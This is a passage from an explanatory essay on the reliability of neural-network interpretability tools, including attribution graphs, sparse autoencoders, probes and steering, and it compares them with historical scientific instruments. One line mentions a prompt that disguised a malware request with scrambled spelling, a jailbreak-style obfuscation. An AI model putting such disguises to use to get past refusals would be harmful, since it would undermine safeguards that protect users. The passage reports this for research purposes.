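so halving the distance cuts the bound to a quarter. A ReLU has a corner where no such M exists. But a network built only from linear steps and ReLUs is exactly linear until some ReLU switches on or off, so the estimate is exact if none switches on the straight line between a and a′. In the example, the estimate is right for a move from 2 to 1.5 and wrong for a move from 2 to 0.5. Language models also contain smooth nonlinear steps. A guaranteed M for a deep network has to allow for the worst case at every layer, which usually makes the bound too loose to be useful.

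In practice, checking the error is easier than bounding it. Running the real patch on the highest-scoring components removes false positives, but it doesn't find components that wrongly scored 0, so researchers also need to patch a random sample of the low-scoring components. Another option is to average the gradient at several points between a and a′, which amounts to integrated gradients for one component. The estimate approaches the true effect of the patch as more points are used. In the example, the two points 0.5 and 1.5 are enough, because their gradients of 1 and 0 average to 0.5, and multiplying by −2 gives −1.

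### Two circuits for one behaviour

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers propose as the mechanism behind some behaviour. They usually test it by switching off everything else and checking whether the behaviour persists, a test that more than one circuit can pass.

Suppose a network has to report whether two inputs x and y, each 0 or 1, are different. It contains two groups of neurons:

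- Group A computes ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x), which asks whether either input is larger than the other.
- Group B computes ReLU(x + y) − 2 × ReLU(x + y − 1), which counts the ones and cancels the count if there are two.

Groups A and B each give 1 when the inputs differ and 0 otherwise. The network adds the two results and answers "different" if the sum is above 0.5, so either group alone is enough to give the right answer every time. A researcher who found only A would have a circuit that reproduces the behaviour perfectly but an incomplete account of the network. Patching the groups one at a time could suggest that neither matters, because switching off either one doesn't change the answer.

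Maxime Méloux and co-authors reported in 2025 that, in small networks trained on logic functions, different circuits reproduced the same behaviour and a single circuit could fit several interpretations. These results support a warning by Joshi and colleagues, who also cite evidence that circuits can be brittle when the kind of input changes, that a successful intervention on a part does not show that the part is the mechanism.

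### Attribution graphs

The "AI microscope" that Anthropic described in 2025 combines attribution with a sparse dictionary to trace many steps of a computation at once. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how it works. A language model alternates between attention, which moves information from one position in the text to another, and feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately. The method makes the feed-forward blocks readable and takes the attention as given:

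1. Train a transcoder. This resembles an SAE, but it predicts a feed-forward block's output from the activation going into the block. In the cross-layer version, each latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones.
2. Substitute the transcoder for the feed-forward blocks. The result is the replacement model.
3. Choose a prompt. At each layer and position, add an error node that supplies whatever the transcoder got wrong there. Freeze the attention patterns, which set how much each position draws from the others, at their values in the original run, and do the same for the factors that rescale activations. This gives the local replacement model.
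4. Draw a graph whose nodes are the input tokens, the active latents, the error nodes and the possible outputs. The edge from node s to node t is the activation of s times the fixed weight that connects them.

Freezing leaves the paths between latents linear, so the edges into a latent add up exactly to its score before the threshold, without the approximation error found in attribution patching. For "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through latents that promote their first letters. An unpruned graph can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes with the most influence on the output. The pruned graph typically has a tenth of the nodes and explains 20% less of the behaviour.

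For the chosen prompt, the local replacement model also reproduces every activation and output of the original model, but it would do so with any transcoder, however inaccurate, because the error nodes supply whatever the transcoder misses. Suppose a block's true output along some direction is 5 and the active latents supply 3 and 1. The error node supplies the remaining 1. If the transcoder had learned nothing and supplied 0, the error node would supply 5, and the total would still be right.

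### What the graph assumes about the original

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so tracing stops when it reaches one. One prompt disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace why the model refused.

Frozen attention causes a different gap, because the graph does not show why the model attended to a particular word. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally", and the graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally". It does not show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. When the researchers asked in what year the Second World War ended and offered three answers, the graph similarly omitted the step that picked out 1945. In both cases, we can predict what the graph will miss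 from how the method is built, just as we can predict from a lens's aperture what detail it will miss. The graph also omits inactive latents, although the model sometimes gives an answer because other latents have suppressed one for "can't answer".

The largest assumption is that the original model computes its results by the same steps as the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a transcoder with no error on its training data could use different ones. The measures they report compare different things:

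| Measure | Result | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Same most likely next token, without error nodes or freezing | 50% of prompts | Replacement model and original |
| Completeness score | 0.80 in one example | Latents and error nodes as direct inputs within the graph |
| Replacement score | 0.61 in the same example | Paths with and without error nodes within the graph |
| Influence in the graph against the effect of removing a latent on later latents | Rank correlation of 0.72 over 20 prompts | Graph and original |
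| Effect of a disturbance one layer later | Cosine similarity of about 0.8 | Local replacement model and original, both with frozen attention |

The first result is for an 18-layer research model and a transcoder with 10 million latents. The test included only prompts that the original model answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easy ones.

The two graph scores don't involve any intervention on the original model. The replacement score falls faster because errors build up along a path. If latents and tokens supply 80% of the input at every step, 64% of the influence along a two-step path is free of error nodes, compared with 41% along a four-step path. This helps cross-layer transcoders, whose paths are short. With an ordinary transcoder for each layer, the example in the table scores 0.78 and 0.37.

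But a shortcut in the graph may not exist in the model. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from single-layer transcoders contains latents for Copenhagen and Denmark that reinforce each other over many layers. The cross-layer graph compresses the chain of Copenhagen latents and hides this interaction. If the original model does work this way, the cross-layer graph is less accurate despite its better score.

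Intervening on the original model is a better test, though some of the agreement is nearly automatic. Ameisen and colleagues point out that if attention stays frozen, suppressing a latent almost has to affect the latents it feeds directly, because the weights between them are fixed. Whether the effect continues through later steps is more informative. The local replacement model's predictions of a disturbance's direction get less accurate over later layers, and its predictions of the size can be badly wrong. In their case studies, the researchers usually got the effects they expected. But they often had to push a latent well below zero to change the output, and they typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect, which makes a rough hypothesis easier to confirm.

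### Evaluations since 2025

Neuronpedia, a site that hosts interpretability tools, reports that researchers from five organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have worked together to replicate and extend attribution graphs, so the procedure can be repeated outside the laboratory that invented it. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 that accepts images. Human experts there derive the final circuit from the graph, so the last step depends on their judgement.

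Much of the newer measurement work concerns the graph scores. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares transcoder designs on 100 prompts. Its own design, which shares one budget of active latents among all layers, has a replacement score of 0.617 and a completeness score of 0.902. A design with the same total budget, but a set amount for each layer, scores 0.577 and 0.894. So error nodes account for somewhat less of the graph when the transcoder is better. These scores do not show whether the latents the transcoder adds to the graph play the same role in the original model.

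A planned rhyme, like "rabbit" in Anthropic's couplet, allows a sharper test. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen set two conditions for saying that a model plans a word. Something inside the model must predict the word before the model produces it, and it must causally affect whether the model produces the word. Either condition can fail, and testing the second requires an intervention.

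*DifFRACT* (2026) removes the error nodes. It replaces all 32 feed-forward blocks of the image generator FLUX.1 [schnell] with transcoders and compares the resulting images with the original model's on 512 prompts. The images are qualitatively the same, though not identical. This is a demanding test of the transcoders, because an error in any block can distort the output of every later block. *DifFRACT* concludes that the transcoders are faithful enough for circuit analysis, but this goes further than the evidence, because two systems can produce the same outputs in different ways, as groups A and B do in the earlier example.

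## Whether an instrument can be trusted without a theory

None of the tools examined so far has a theory as complete as Abbe's, yet researchers use them every day. Biologists likewise used microscopes for two centuries without such a theory. In *Microscopes*, Hacking argues that they were right to believe much of what they saw, and that theory still accounts for only a small part of microscopists' confidence. If his argument also applies to neural networks, the gaps in the theory of SAEs, probes and attribution methods matter less than they seem to.

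### Belief without optics

Before Abbe published his theory in 1873, microscopists explained their images by ordinary refraction, which does not correctly account for fine detail. They still held many true beliefs about what was on the slide, and Abbe's theory did not overturn them.

One of Hacking's examples is the field emission microscope, which produces pictures of large molecules. Its users at first thought the pictures were something like shadows of the molecules, formed by absorption. The accepted explanation later changed to diffraction, but people went on treating the same pictures as correct. If their confidence had come from the theory of the instrument, it should have decreased when that theory was replaced.

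Everyday practice also supports Hacking. Few biologists know much optics. Interference-contrast microscopes produce uneven fringes around objects, and users learn to disregard them whether or not they know the cause. They acquire this skill by handling specimens. According to Hacking, a beginner cannot tell a speck of dust from a fruit fly's salivary gland until he starts dissecting a fly under low magnification. Theory can even mislead, as when people expected the beam of an electron microscope to burn up any specimen almost at once.

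The history is less favourable to Hacking than this suggests. He reports that Xavier Bichat, often regarded as the founder of histology, banned the microscope from his laboratory in 1800, and he considers the ban sensible because microscopes then showed mostly artifacts. As late as the 1860s, microscopists debated whether certain globules, which turned out to be artifacts, were part of living tissue. Microscopists of that period could not tell which of their beliefs were true, as we now can with better instruments.

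The field emission pictures also had support from outside the instrument. August Kekulé had proposed in 1865 that benzene molecules are rings of six carbon atoms, and the pictures seemed to confirm this. The users still had a good theory of the specimen when they no longer had one of the microscope. Interpretability researchers have no comparable theory of what a language model should contain.

### Needles, dots and a labelled grid

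Hacking gives grounds for trusting an image beyond how convincing it looks, beginning with intervention. A biologist injecting fluid into part of a cell sees a tiny glass needle jerk through the cell wall, then sees the fluid leave its tip as she turns a screw on a large plunger outside the microscope. If a structure responds to the needle as a physical object would, it is hard to dismiss as an optical artifact.

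Another reason to trust an instrument is that an unrelated physical process gives the same result. Under a low-power electron microscope, blood platelets contain small dots called dense bodies. Hacking's mentor, Richard Skaer, expected to prove that they were artifacts. Experimenters mounted slices of platelets on a fine metal grid with a letter in each square. They photographed the slices with an electron microscope, applied a fluorescent stain, and photographed them again with a fluorescence microscope. The letters identified the same patch of cell in both pictures, and the dots were in the same places. Skaer changed his mind after five minutes with the pictures. Hacking argues that it would be a preposterous coincidence if two processes with almost nothing in common produced the same pattern of false dots.

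The comparison shows that the electron microscope did not produce the dots, but both pictures came from the same slices, so a fault introduced in cutting them could appear in both. The comparison also does not identify the dots, which Hacking says is a job for biochemistry.

The grid is Hacking's strongest case. Its makers draw a large lettered grid in ink, shrink it photographically and deposit metal on it. Any of a dozen kinds of microscope then shows the letters. They know the image is right because they made the object. The nearest equivalent for an interpretability tool is a network built with known contents.

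These substitutes rely on more theory than Hacking's emphasis suggests. He says himself that people design a microscope "knowing in principle exactly how it will work", because optics is so well understood. Users can ignore optics partly because the manufacturer has already applied it. The argument from coincidence also needs physics, since an observer who knew nothing about electrons or fluorescence could not say whether the two processes might share a source of error. Hacking's claim is most plausible as a description of what convinces users. Interpretability researchers usually build their own tools, so no manufacturer has already worked out the theory for them.

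### The mesosome

Electron microscopists studying the mesosome, an apparent pouch of membrane inside certain bacteria, learned how hard it can be to judge whether methods agree. The mesosome was named in 1960, and for more than twenty years many microbiologists believed it existed. It was too small to see with a light microscope, and electron microscopes require a vacuum, so every specimen needed heavy preparation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Biology* describes two main techniques. In one, microscopists embedded chemically treated cells in resin and cut them into very thin slices. In the other, they froze cells quickly and fractured them along their membranes.

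Mesosomes also fitted a theory about the specimen. In 1963, François Jacob and his colleagues had proposed that a bacterium's DNA is attached to its membrane, and that the membrane's growth pulls the two copies of the DNA apart. Mesosomes often appeared in contact with the DNA, so they looked like the attachment. Unlike Kekulé's theory, which had supported a correct belief, this plausible theory helped to sustain the mistaken belief that mesosomes were real.

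Nanninga (2023), in *Molecular Cytology of 'Little Animals'*, recalls the experiments that made him doubt mesosomes. From about 1967 he froze and fractured cells of *Bacillus subtilis* without first treating them chemically, and found no mesosomes. When he treated the cells with osmium tetroxide, the standard fixative, before freezing them, mesosomes appeared. *The Bacterial Nucleoid*, a memoir by another member of the same laboratory, also reports no sign of them in the unfixed cells. Slicing and fracturing are very different ways of looking inside a cell, but both could show mesosomes when the cells had first been given the same chemical treatment.

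Other scientists met these results with disbelief and sometimes hostility, and Nanninga softened the conclusion of his 1971 paper. The skeptics had some reason for caution, because a particular technique can fail to show a real structure. Nanninga notes that the bacterial DNA was also hard to make out, although it was certainly there.

Philosophers have since argued about what settled the matter. They call a result robust if independent methods agree on it. Sylvia Culp's *Defending Robustness* (1994) responds to the historian Nicolas Rasmussen, who argued that robustness fails as a test of what is real. For 15 years, microscopists had treated images from various preparation techniques as evidence for mesosomes. Culp replies that the more robust body of evidence eventually counted against mesosomes, and that microscopists were right to follow it. The weak point of this reply is that nobody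 can measure which of two conflicting bodies of evidence is more robust.

Hudson (1999), in *Mesosomes*, rejects the appeal to robustness and argues that microscopists asked whether the process behind each picture was reliable. Experiments showing that the fixatives damaged membranes gave them a reason to distrust the pictures. The philosopher Marcel Weber similarly sees the episode as an ordinary demonstration that the fixative caused the mesosomes.

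Hudson and Weber's account fits Nanninga's experiment better, because he changed one step of the preparation and the structure appeared. Interpretability researchers can easily run similar experiments. When Paulo and Belrose changed only an SAE's random seed, many of its latents disappeared. A probe fails a similar test if it still predicts sentiment from a network with random weights. Researchers can run these experiments without a full theory of the instrument, but they have to suspect the right step.

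An artifact can also carry information about the specimen. *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont* reports that mesosome-like structures were frequent in *Bacillus subtilis* treated with diaphorin, a toxic compound, and inconspicuous in untreated cells. It attributes mesosomes to chemical fixatives but interprets their frequency as a sign of membrane damage. So a pattern may vary reliably with the specimen without depicting anything in the living cell. Similarly, a latent or probe score might track a property of the input without corresponding to a feature the network uses.

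### Injecting a direction

In a neural network, the closest equivalent to microinjection is steering, in which the researcher adds a chosen amount of a direction d to an activation. If adding a supposed refusal direction makes the model refuse harmless requests, the later layers must respond to that change. However, Joshi and colleagues cite work in which a linear probe was accurate, but steering along its direction did not reliably change the model's behaviour.

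Steering provides weaker evidence than the needle does. The biologist can watch the plunger move without a microscope, and what comes out of the needle does not depend on the optics. But the researcher usually gets d from the SAE or probe whose output is in question. She knows exactly how much of d she has added, but she still doesn't know what d means, which is what she was trying to find out.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an old standard in biology, the *vera causa* (true cause) ideal, under which scientists must show that a proposed cause exists, that it can produce the effect, and that it is responsible for the effect in the case at hand. The evidence that the cause exists must be more than the fact that it would explain the effect. Successful steering shows that a change along d can produce refusal, but not that such a change is responsible for the model's ordinary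 refusals.

A better test of whether d is responsible for refusals is to remove the component along d and check whether ordinary refusals stop. This test can miss a real cause if the network has a backup, as in the earlier example where either of two groups of neurons was enough to detect that two inputs differed.

### When an intervention takes another path

Aleksandar Makelov and co-authors found that an intervention can succeed through a path the network does not normally use. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites this work among findings that a plausible explanation can be incomplete or even entirely confabulated.

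A small example of this kind has an activation of three numbers. For an input with a property of strength s, the activation is (s, 0, s), and the later layers compute

output = 2 × (second number) + (third number).

The output is therefore s, and it depends entirely on the third number. The first number also tracks the property, but no later step uses it. The second could affect the output, but it is 0 on every normal input.

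Suppose a researcher believes that the network stores the property along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. To test this, she runs the network with s = 0 and replaces the activation's component along v with the one from a run with s = 1:

new activation = a + (v · a′ − v · a) × v.

Here a is (0, 0, 0) and a′ is (1, 0, 1). The component changes by 1/√2, so the new activation is (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the output is 2 × 0.5 + 0 = 1. The network also outputs 1 when s really is 1, so the test seems to confirm v, even though v leaves out the third number, the only one through which the property normally affects the output.

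The direction v correlated with the property through the first number and influenced the output through the second. A probe reading along v would also predict the property perfectly, because v · a always equals s/√2. So a probe and an intervention can give matching results for a direction that plays no part in the normal computation.

Searching for the direction with the strongest effect makes the problem worse. In this network, the strongest direction changes the output by about 2.08, more than twice the effect of the true path, because that direction also mixes in the second number.

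A researcher could catch this error by swapping the numbers one at a time. Swapping the first or the second has no effect, because nothing reads the first and the second is 0 in both runs, but swapping the third changes the output to 1. The researcher could also notice that the intervention made the second number 0.5, a value that no normal input produces. Both checks are harder in a real network, where thousands of numbers vary together and the relevant parts may not correspond to single numbers. Choosing the right parts to test separately requires some idea of how the tool could go wrong.

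### How independent the methods are

An SAE latent, a probe and a steering experiment may all point to the same direction. By Hacking's argument from coincidence, this agreement would be strong evidence if the methods were unrelated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ways methods can be independent. They can use different physical processes, as light and electron microscopes do, or scientists can rely on different theoretical assumptions to interpret their data. The standard example of agreement between independent methods is the measurement of Avogadro's number, which links the mass of a substance to its number of atoms. The physicist Jean Perrin counted thirteen independent ways to measure it.

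SAEs and linear probes are much more closely related. Both read the same activations and can find only directions, although an SAE also assumes sparsity and a probe needs labels. Steering is more independent because the researcher observes the model's behaviour, but she still assumes that adding a direction changes one meaningful thing, and she usually takes that direction from an SAE or a probe.

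A skewed collection of texts can make all three misleading at once. In the earlier network, French has strength 1 and food has strength 2, along perpendicular directions. If every French text in the collection is a recipe and no other text mentions food, then every activation, considering only these two features, is either (1, 2) or (0, 0).

- The difference between the average activations of French and other texts is (1, 2).
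- An SAE can reconstruct everything with a single latent that points along (1, 2), and sparsity favours this over two latents.
- Adding (1, 2) to an activation strengthens French, so the model may well switch to French.

Someone who checked only the language of the output would find that three methods agree perfectly on a "French" direction, even though that direction is mostly about food. The methods share this error because they use the same texts, just as the mesosome experiments shared an error because they used the same fixative. Testing the direction on a few French news stories and English recipes would reveal the mistake, but applying another tool to the same texts would not.

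Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose each method reports a false feature in 10% of the cases where there is nothing to find. Both will do so in 1% of cases if their errors are independent, but in 10% if the errors come from a common source, in which case the second method adds nothing. Nobody has measured where SAEs and probes fall between these extremes, and the answer probably depends on the type of error. Agreement with a probe is useful evidence that a direction is not an artifact of an SAE's sparsity rule, because the probe has no such rule. It provides little evidence about whether the feature is linear.

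Disagreement between methods can be more informative than agreement. Chanin and colleagues discovered absorption when a probe and an SAE gave conflicting results for the first letter of "short", and they resolved the conflict by intervening on the model. This is closer to Nanninga's approach than to Skaer's, because they reached the explanation by finding out why the two methods differed.

The same problem affects complete explanations of a network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two research groups that studied one algorithmic task and proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same model. Both accounts seemed valid, and each had passed its own tests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest choosing between such accounts by the standards that philosophers of science apply to theories, such as simplicity and success on new data.

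### Judging tools by results

Some researchers think the search for a theory is the wrong priority. In an approach its supporters call pragmatic interpretability, they choose a task whose success they can measure, try several tools, and keep whichever works best. For instance, if people have already labelled which names belong to basketball players, researchers can test whether a latent helps to identify those names without knowing what it represents.

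Two large comparisons in 2025 applied this standard to SAEs, with discouraging results. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, summarise both:

- **Detection on existing data.** Kantamneni and co-authors assembled 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a tweet is happy. They trained one simple classifier on the activations of Gemma 2 9B and another on the output of an SAE. They also tried tasks with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. The SAE added no predictive power in any of these settings.
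- **Detection on synthetic data.** Wu and co-authors generated texts with and without each of 500 concepts and tested methods on Gemma 2 2B. Four simpler methods beat the SAE, including a linear classifier and just asking a language model whether the concept was present.
- **Steering.** Wu and co-authors also asked the model to work a concept into its answers, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge when recommending places to visit. Another language model graded the answers for fluency, relevance and use of the concept. Prompting the model and fine-tuning it (training it further on examples) both worked better than increasing an SAE latent.

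Partly in response, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced it would give SAE research lower priority. Probes have done better by this standard, as their use in Gemini shows.

Peng and colleagues suggest that SAEs do worse at detection because their reconstructions lose information, but this can't be the whole explanation. An SAE cannot add information, but its encoder is nonlinear, so it could in principle make a property easier for a linear classifier to detect. On the tasks compared, it did not help enough to matter.

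Comparisons with probes and prompting are a fair and valuable test of usefulness, and they revealed a problem that years of finding readable latents had not. But they are a poor test of whether latents match features. A probe is fitted to labels for the exact question being tested, while an SAE's dictionary is fixed before the question is chosen. Prompting won the steering comparison without showing what is inside the model. Winning or losing such a comparison therefore doesn't establish whether a tool describes the network correctly.

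Success on a task also doesn't show where else the tool will work, as Joshi and colleagues point out in reply to the pragmatic position. They accept that steering can induce refusal, and that concepts extracted from a chess program have helped grandmasters improve. But they argue that researchers need to know which conditions a success depends on before they can expect it elsewhere. For example, a tool meant to detect French that actually responds to food works only while the two occur together. A pragmatist would reply that researchers can collect new texts and test again. This works well when somebody can label the new cases, but there is no agreed way to label, say, whether a model has recognised that it is being tested.

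### Discovery and detection

Peng and colleagues defend SAEs by arguing that the failed tests all supplied a known concept and used the SAE to act on it, while the successes come from tasks where the goal is to find the concept. Three of them later developed the atomic theory of features, so they are not neutral about SAEs, but their distinction is useful. A linear probe cannot find a concept that nobody thought to label, whereas an SAE produces a long list of candidates.

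One of their two main examples is work by Movva and co-authors on large collections of text, including news headlines paired with the number of readers who engaged with each. They trained an SAE on embeddings of the texts and selected the latents that best predicted the outcome. A language model then described what each latent responded to, and the descriptions became hypotheses about why some headlines do better. The headline SAE included latents for "economic inequality" and "how to" questions.

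Using an SAE to generate hypotheses requires very little theory of the instrument. Once someone has the hypothesis that "how to" headlines attract readers, people can test it by labeling new headlines by hand and comparing engagement figures. The SAE plays no part in that test, so it does not matter whether its latents match anything in the network. Instability is also less of a problem, since a second run with different latents may suggest more hypotheses. However, failing to find a concept does not show that the concept is absent, because the dictionary may have missed or absorbed it.

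Their other example is the use of transcoder latents to find out which concepts a language model represents while it adds numbers or writes a poem. The concepts are again unknown in advance, but researchers can't check them against engagement figures because the claim is about the network itself. They can intervene on the network, as Anthropic's team did with "rabbit", but they are then relying on the kind of test that v passed in the three-number example. A theory of the tool, which researchers can do without when making discoveries about headlines, is therefore much harder to do without when making discoveries about the model.

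## Whether a theory of the tool can be tested without circularity

A theory of the tool is useful only if there is some reason to believe it. For SAEs, researchers often reason in a circle:

1. Latents match the network's features because each activation is a sum of a few feature directions.
2. Activations are sums of a few feature directions because SAEs and linear probes keep finding directions with clear meanings.

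Someone who trusts sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because they accept the linear representation hypothesis, and accepts the hypothesis because SAEs work, has given no independent reason to accept either. The reasoning isn't completely circular, because SAEs could have failed. But their success is strong evidence for the hypothesis only if they would probably fail when it is false.

### Detectors and thermometers

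In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves with large aluminium bars. Other groups built similar bars and found nothing. To decide whose detectors worked, physicists needed to know whether detectable waves were reaching the Earth, but they needed a working detector to find that out. The sociologist Harry Collins, who interviewed many of the physicists, called this circularity the experimenter's regress in *Changing Order* (1985).

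Collins argues that calibration, the obvious way to avoid the circularity, could not by itself settle the dispute between Weber and his critics, because it assumes that the test signal resembles the unknown one. The critics sent electrical pulses of known strength into their bars and showed that their analysis detected the pulses better than Weber's did. Weber replied that real gravitational waves might produce a different kind of signal.

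The philosopher Allan Franklin thinks physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's claim anyway. Weber once reported that his bar and another group's had registered signals at the same moments. But the two groups had recorded times in different time zones, so his analysis had matched signals that were more than four hours apart.

Thermometry had a simpler version of the same problem, which the philosopher Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). A mercury thermometer shows the length of a column of mercury. To convert length into temperature, we need a rule, and to test the rule, we would have to know the temperature already. Early instrument makers marked the column at the freezing and boiling points of water and divided the space between the marks into equal degrees. This assumes that the liquid expands evenly as it warms, but when a mercury thermometer made this way reads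 50, an alcohol one reads about 44 and a water one about 26.

In the eighteenth century, Jean-André De Luc tested thermometer liquids by mixing hot and cold water in known amounts. Equal amounts at 0 and 100 degrees should give a mixture at 50, and mercury's reading came closest. But this test assumes that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree, which nobody could check without a thermometer they already trusted.

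In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a test for thermometers that needed very little theory. An object has only one temperature at a time, so if a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, all thermometers of that type must agree. Mercury thermometers failed at high temperatures, where those made from different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees. Air thermometers passed, even when Regnault filled them with air of different densities. Regnault recognised that this did not prove air thermometers were right, since they could all be wrong in the same way.

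### Regnault's test for dictionaries

Regnault's test was to vary something that should make no difference, such as the glass. The random seed should likewise make no difference to an SAE. Fewer than half of the latents in Paulo and Belrose's SAEs matched across seeds, so these SAEs fail the test. The small L1 SAEs from earlier studies come much closer to passing.

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability methods must meet this kind of standard before anyone uses them to evaluate models. They want a method to find the same mechanisms on every run and to keep working when the inputs change. In one case they cite, researchers had identified a refusal feature from chat-formatted text, but it failed to generalise to ordinary web text in the same model.

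Failing Regnault's test counts against a dictionary only if there is one right answer, as there is for temperature. A network may have more than one correct set of features. For example, when features lie on a circle, as the days of the week do, dictionaries that choose different directions can be equally accurate.

Agreement between dictionaries trained from different seeds doesn't show that they are accurate, because every run can have the same error. An L1 penalty, for example, favors absorption whatever the seed, so better training could make L1 dictionaries more similar without making them more accurate.

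Repeating an analysis doesn't correct for skewed texts either. Lee and colleagues imagine a collection in which all doctors are men and all men are doctors. A neuron that responds to doctors would then also respond to men, and repeating the analysis on similar text would give the same ambiguous result. The researcher has to find texts about female doctors or men with other jobs.

Peng and colleagues use SAEs to check predictions of the linear representation hypothesis, which adds a theory to Regnault's test. Their check is not viciously circular, because the SAEs' dictionaries could have disagreed. But agreement would also follow from any other account in which training reliably finds the same patterns.

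### Grounds for linear features outside the tools

The toy models of Elhage and colleagues are one source of evidence that doesn't depend on SAEs or probes. They are good evidence for superposition, since training could have dropped the extra features but often gave them overlapping directions instead. They provide no evidence for linearity, however, because each network computed its activation by multiplying the list of features by a matrix and so could only store them linearly.

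Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, try to derive linear features from how language models learn. They describe language with a list of yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a word is royal and whether it is female, and each combination of concepts has its own word. The text so far settles some of these concepts. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" implies that the next word is royal but leaves open whether it is female. The model turns the text into a vector f and each possible next word into a vector g, and gives each word a probability proportional to exp(f · g).

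In this setting, a concept is linear if switching it on always moves g in the same direction, so that queen − king is parallel to woman − man. The model's odds of "queen" against "king" are exp(f · (queen − king)). Suppose that whenever the text leaves gender open, the model gives the same odds of female against male for royal words as for ordinary ones. Then

f · (queen − king) = f · (woman − man)

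for every such text. The two differences therefore have the same component along every direction these texts use. This condition holds if the concepts are independent of each other and the model has learned their odds correctly.

Jiang and colleagues consider the condition too strict for real language, so they give a second argument based on gradient descent (adjusting the numbers in small steps that reduce the loss). Let f₁ be the vector for a text that settles the gender as female, and f₀ the vector for one that settles it as male. For each pair of words that differ only in gender, let Δ be the female word's vector minus the male word's. Training keeps raising f₁ · Δ and lowering f₀ · Δ, because the wrong word should have probability zero, which no finite Δ achieves. An existing theorem shows that the direction of Δ then converges to the one that separates f₁ from f₀ by the widest margin.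 This direction depends only on f₁ and f₀, so it is the same for queen and king as for woman and man.

These arguments make no use of an interpretability tool. Jiang and colleagues also found linear concepts in simulations, and report that the language model LLaMA-2 confirmed some of their predictions. However, the arguments support less than SAE users need:

- The gradient-descent proof keeps the text vectors fixed and considers only two texts, while real training changes everything at once.
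- If every combination of concepts needs its own word, a vocabulary of 100,000 words has room for only 16 concepts, because 17 would need 131,072 words. SAE users look for tens of thousands of features.
- The vectors f and g belong to the model's final step, where the formula itself is linear in each of them. SAEs usually read middle layers, which nonlinear steps follow.
- Nothing in the arguments implies that only a few features are active at a time.

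### Features that are not single directions

Some networks store information in other ways. In 2024 Joshua Engels and co-authors reported that language models represent days of the week and months of the year on circles. Changing a model's position on the circle changed its answers to questions about which day comes a certain number of days later. A circle lies in a plane, so it is compatible with a looser version of the linear representation hypothesis that allows two-dimensional features. But an SAE can reproduce the seven days with seven separate latents, and a user who reads the list of latents will not learn that Sunday is next to Monday on the circle.

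In 2024, Róbert Csordás and co-authors reported a more extreme case in small recurrent networks that had learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. These networks recorded a symbol's position by size rather than direction. In a simplified version, the network stores the first symbol at strength 1 and the second at strength 0.1, so "A, B" becomes A + 0.1B and "B, A" becomes 0.1A + B. No direction stands for "A came first". An SAE could find correct latents for A and B, but anyone who read a latent's strength as how strongly the symbol is present would miss the order. Larger networks in the same study used separate directions for separate positions.

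*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites both findings, among others, as strong evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly. This evidence counts against only the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis. Most features could still have directions, which would make SAEs useful. Nobody knows what share of a language model's features are linear, and measuring it would require a way of finding features that doesn't favour linear ones.

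### Networks with known contents

Researchers can also test a tool on a network whose contents they already know. Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and co-authors released in 2023, turns a short program, such as one that counts how often each symbol appears in a list, into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The compiler gives each variable in the program its own dimensions, so a researcher knows where to find it. This is close to Hacking's lettered grid, but compiled networks are far tidier than trained ones. Because each variable has its own dimensions, an SAE has no overlapping variables to separate. Rohan Gupta and co-authors addressed part of this problem in 2024 with InterpBench, a set of networks trained to follow chosen programs, so that their weights look more like those of ordinary trained networks.

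Board games provide a different kind of known answer. Kenneth Li and co-authors trained a transformer to predict legal moves in Othello, a game played with black and white discs. A nonlinear probe could read the state of the board from the transformer's activations, but a linear probe for black and white did much worse. Neel Nanda and co-authors later found that linear probes worked well when discs were labelled "mine" and "theirs", relative to the player about to move. A disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or theirs and white is to move. Finding its colour therefore requires comparing whose disc it is with whose turn it is, which a linear probe cannot do.

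The Othello result supports linearity in that network, but it also shows how hard the hypothesis is to refute. When a linear probe fails, a defender can always suggest that nobody has tried the right labels. The rules of the game also determine the state of the board but not what the network represents. If an SAE's dictionary for a chess model has no latent for forks (attacks on two pieces at once), the SAE may have missed them, or the network may not represent them.

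Synthetic activations avoid this ambiguity because the researcher generates them from chosen directions. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated an early test of this type and found near-perfect recovery, provided that the L1 penalty was within a certain range. Later tests gave much more varied results:

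| Synthetic data | Features / dimensions | Average number active | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heap and colleagues | 512 / 256 | 5 | Near-perfect for ReLU with a suitable L1 penalty |
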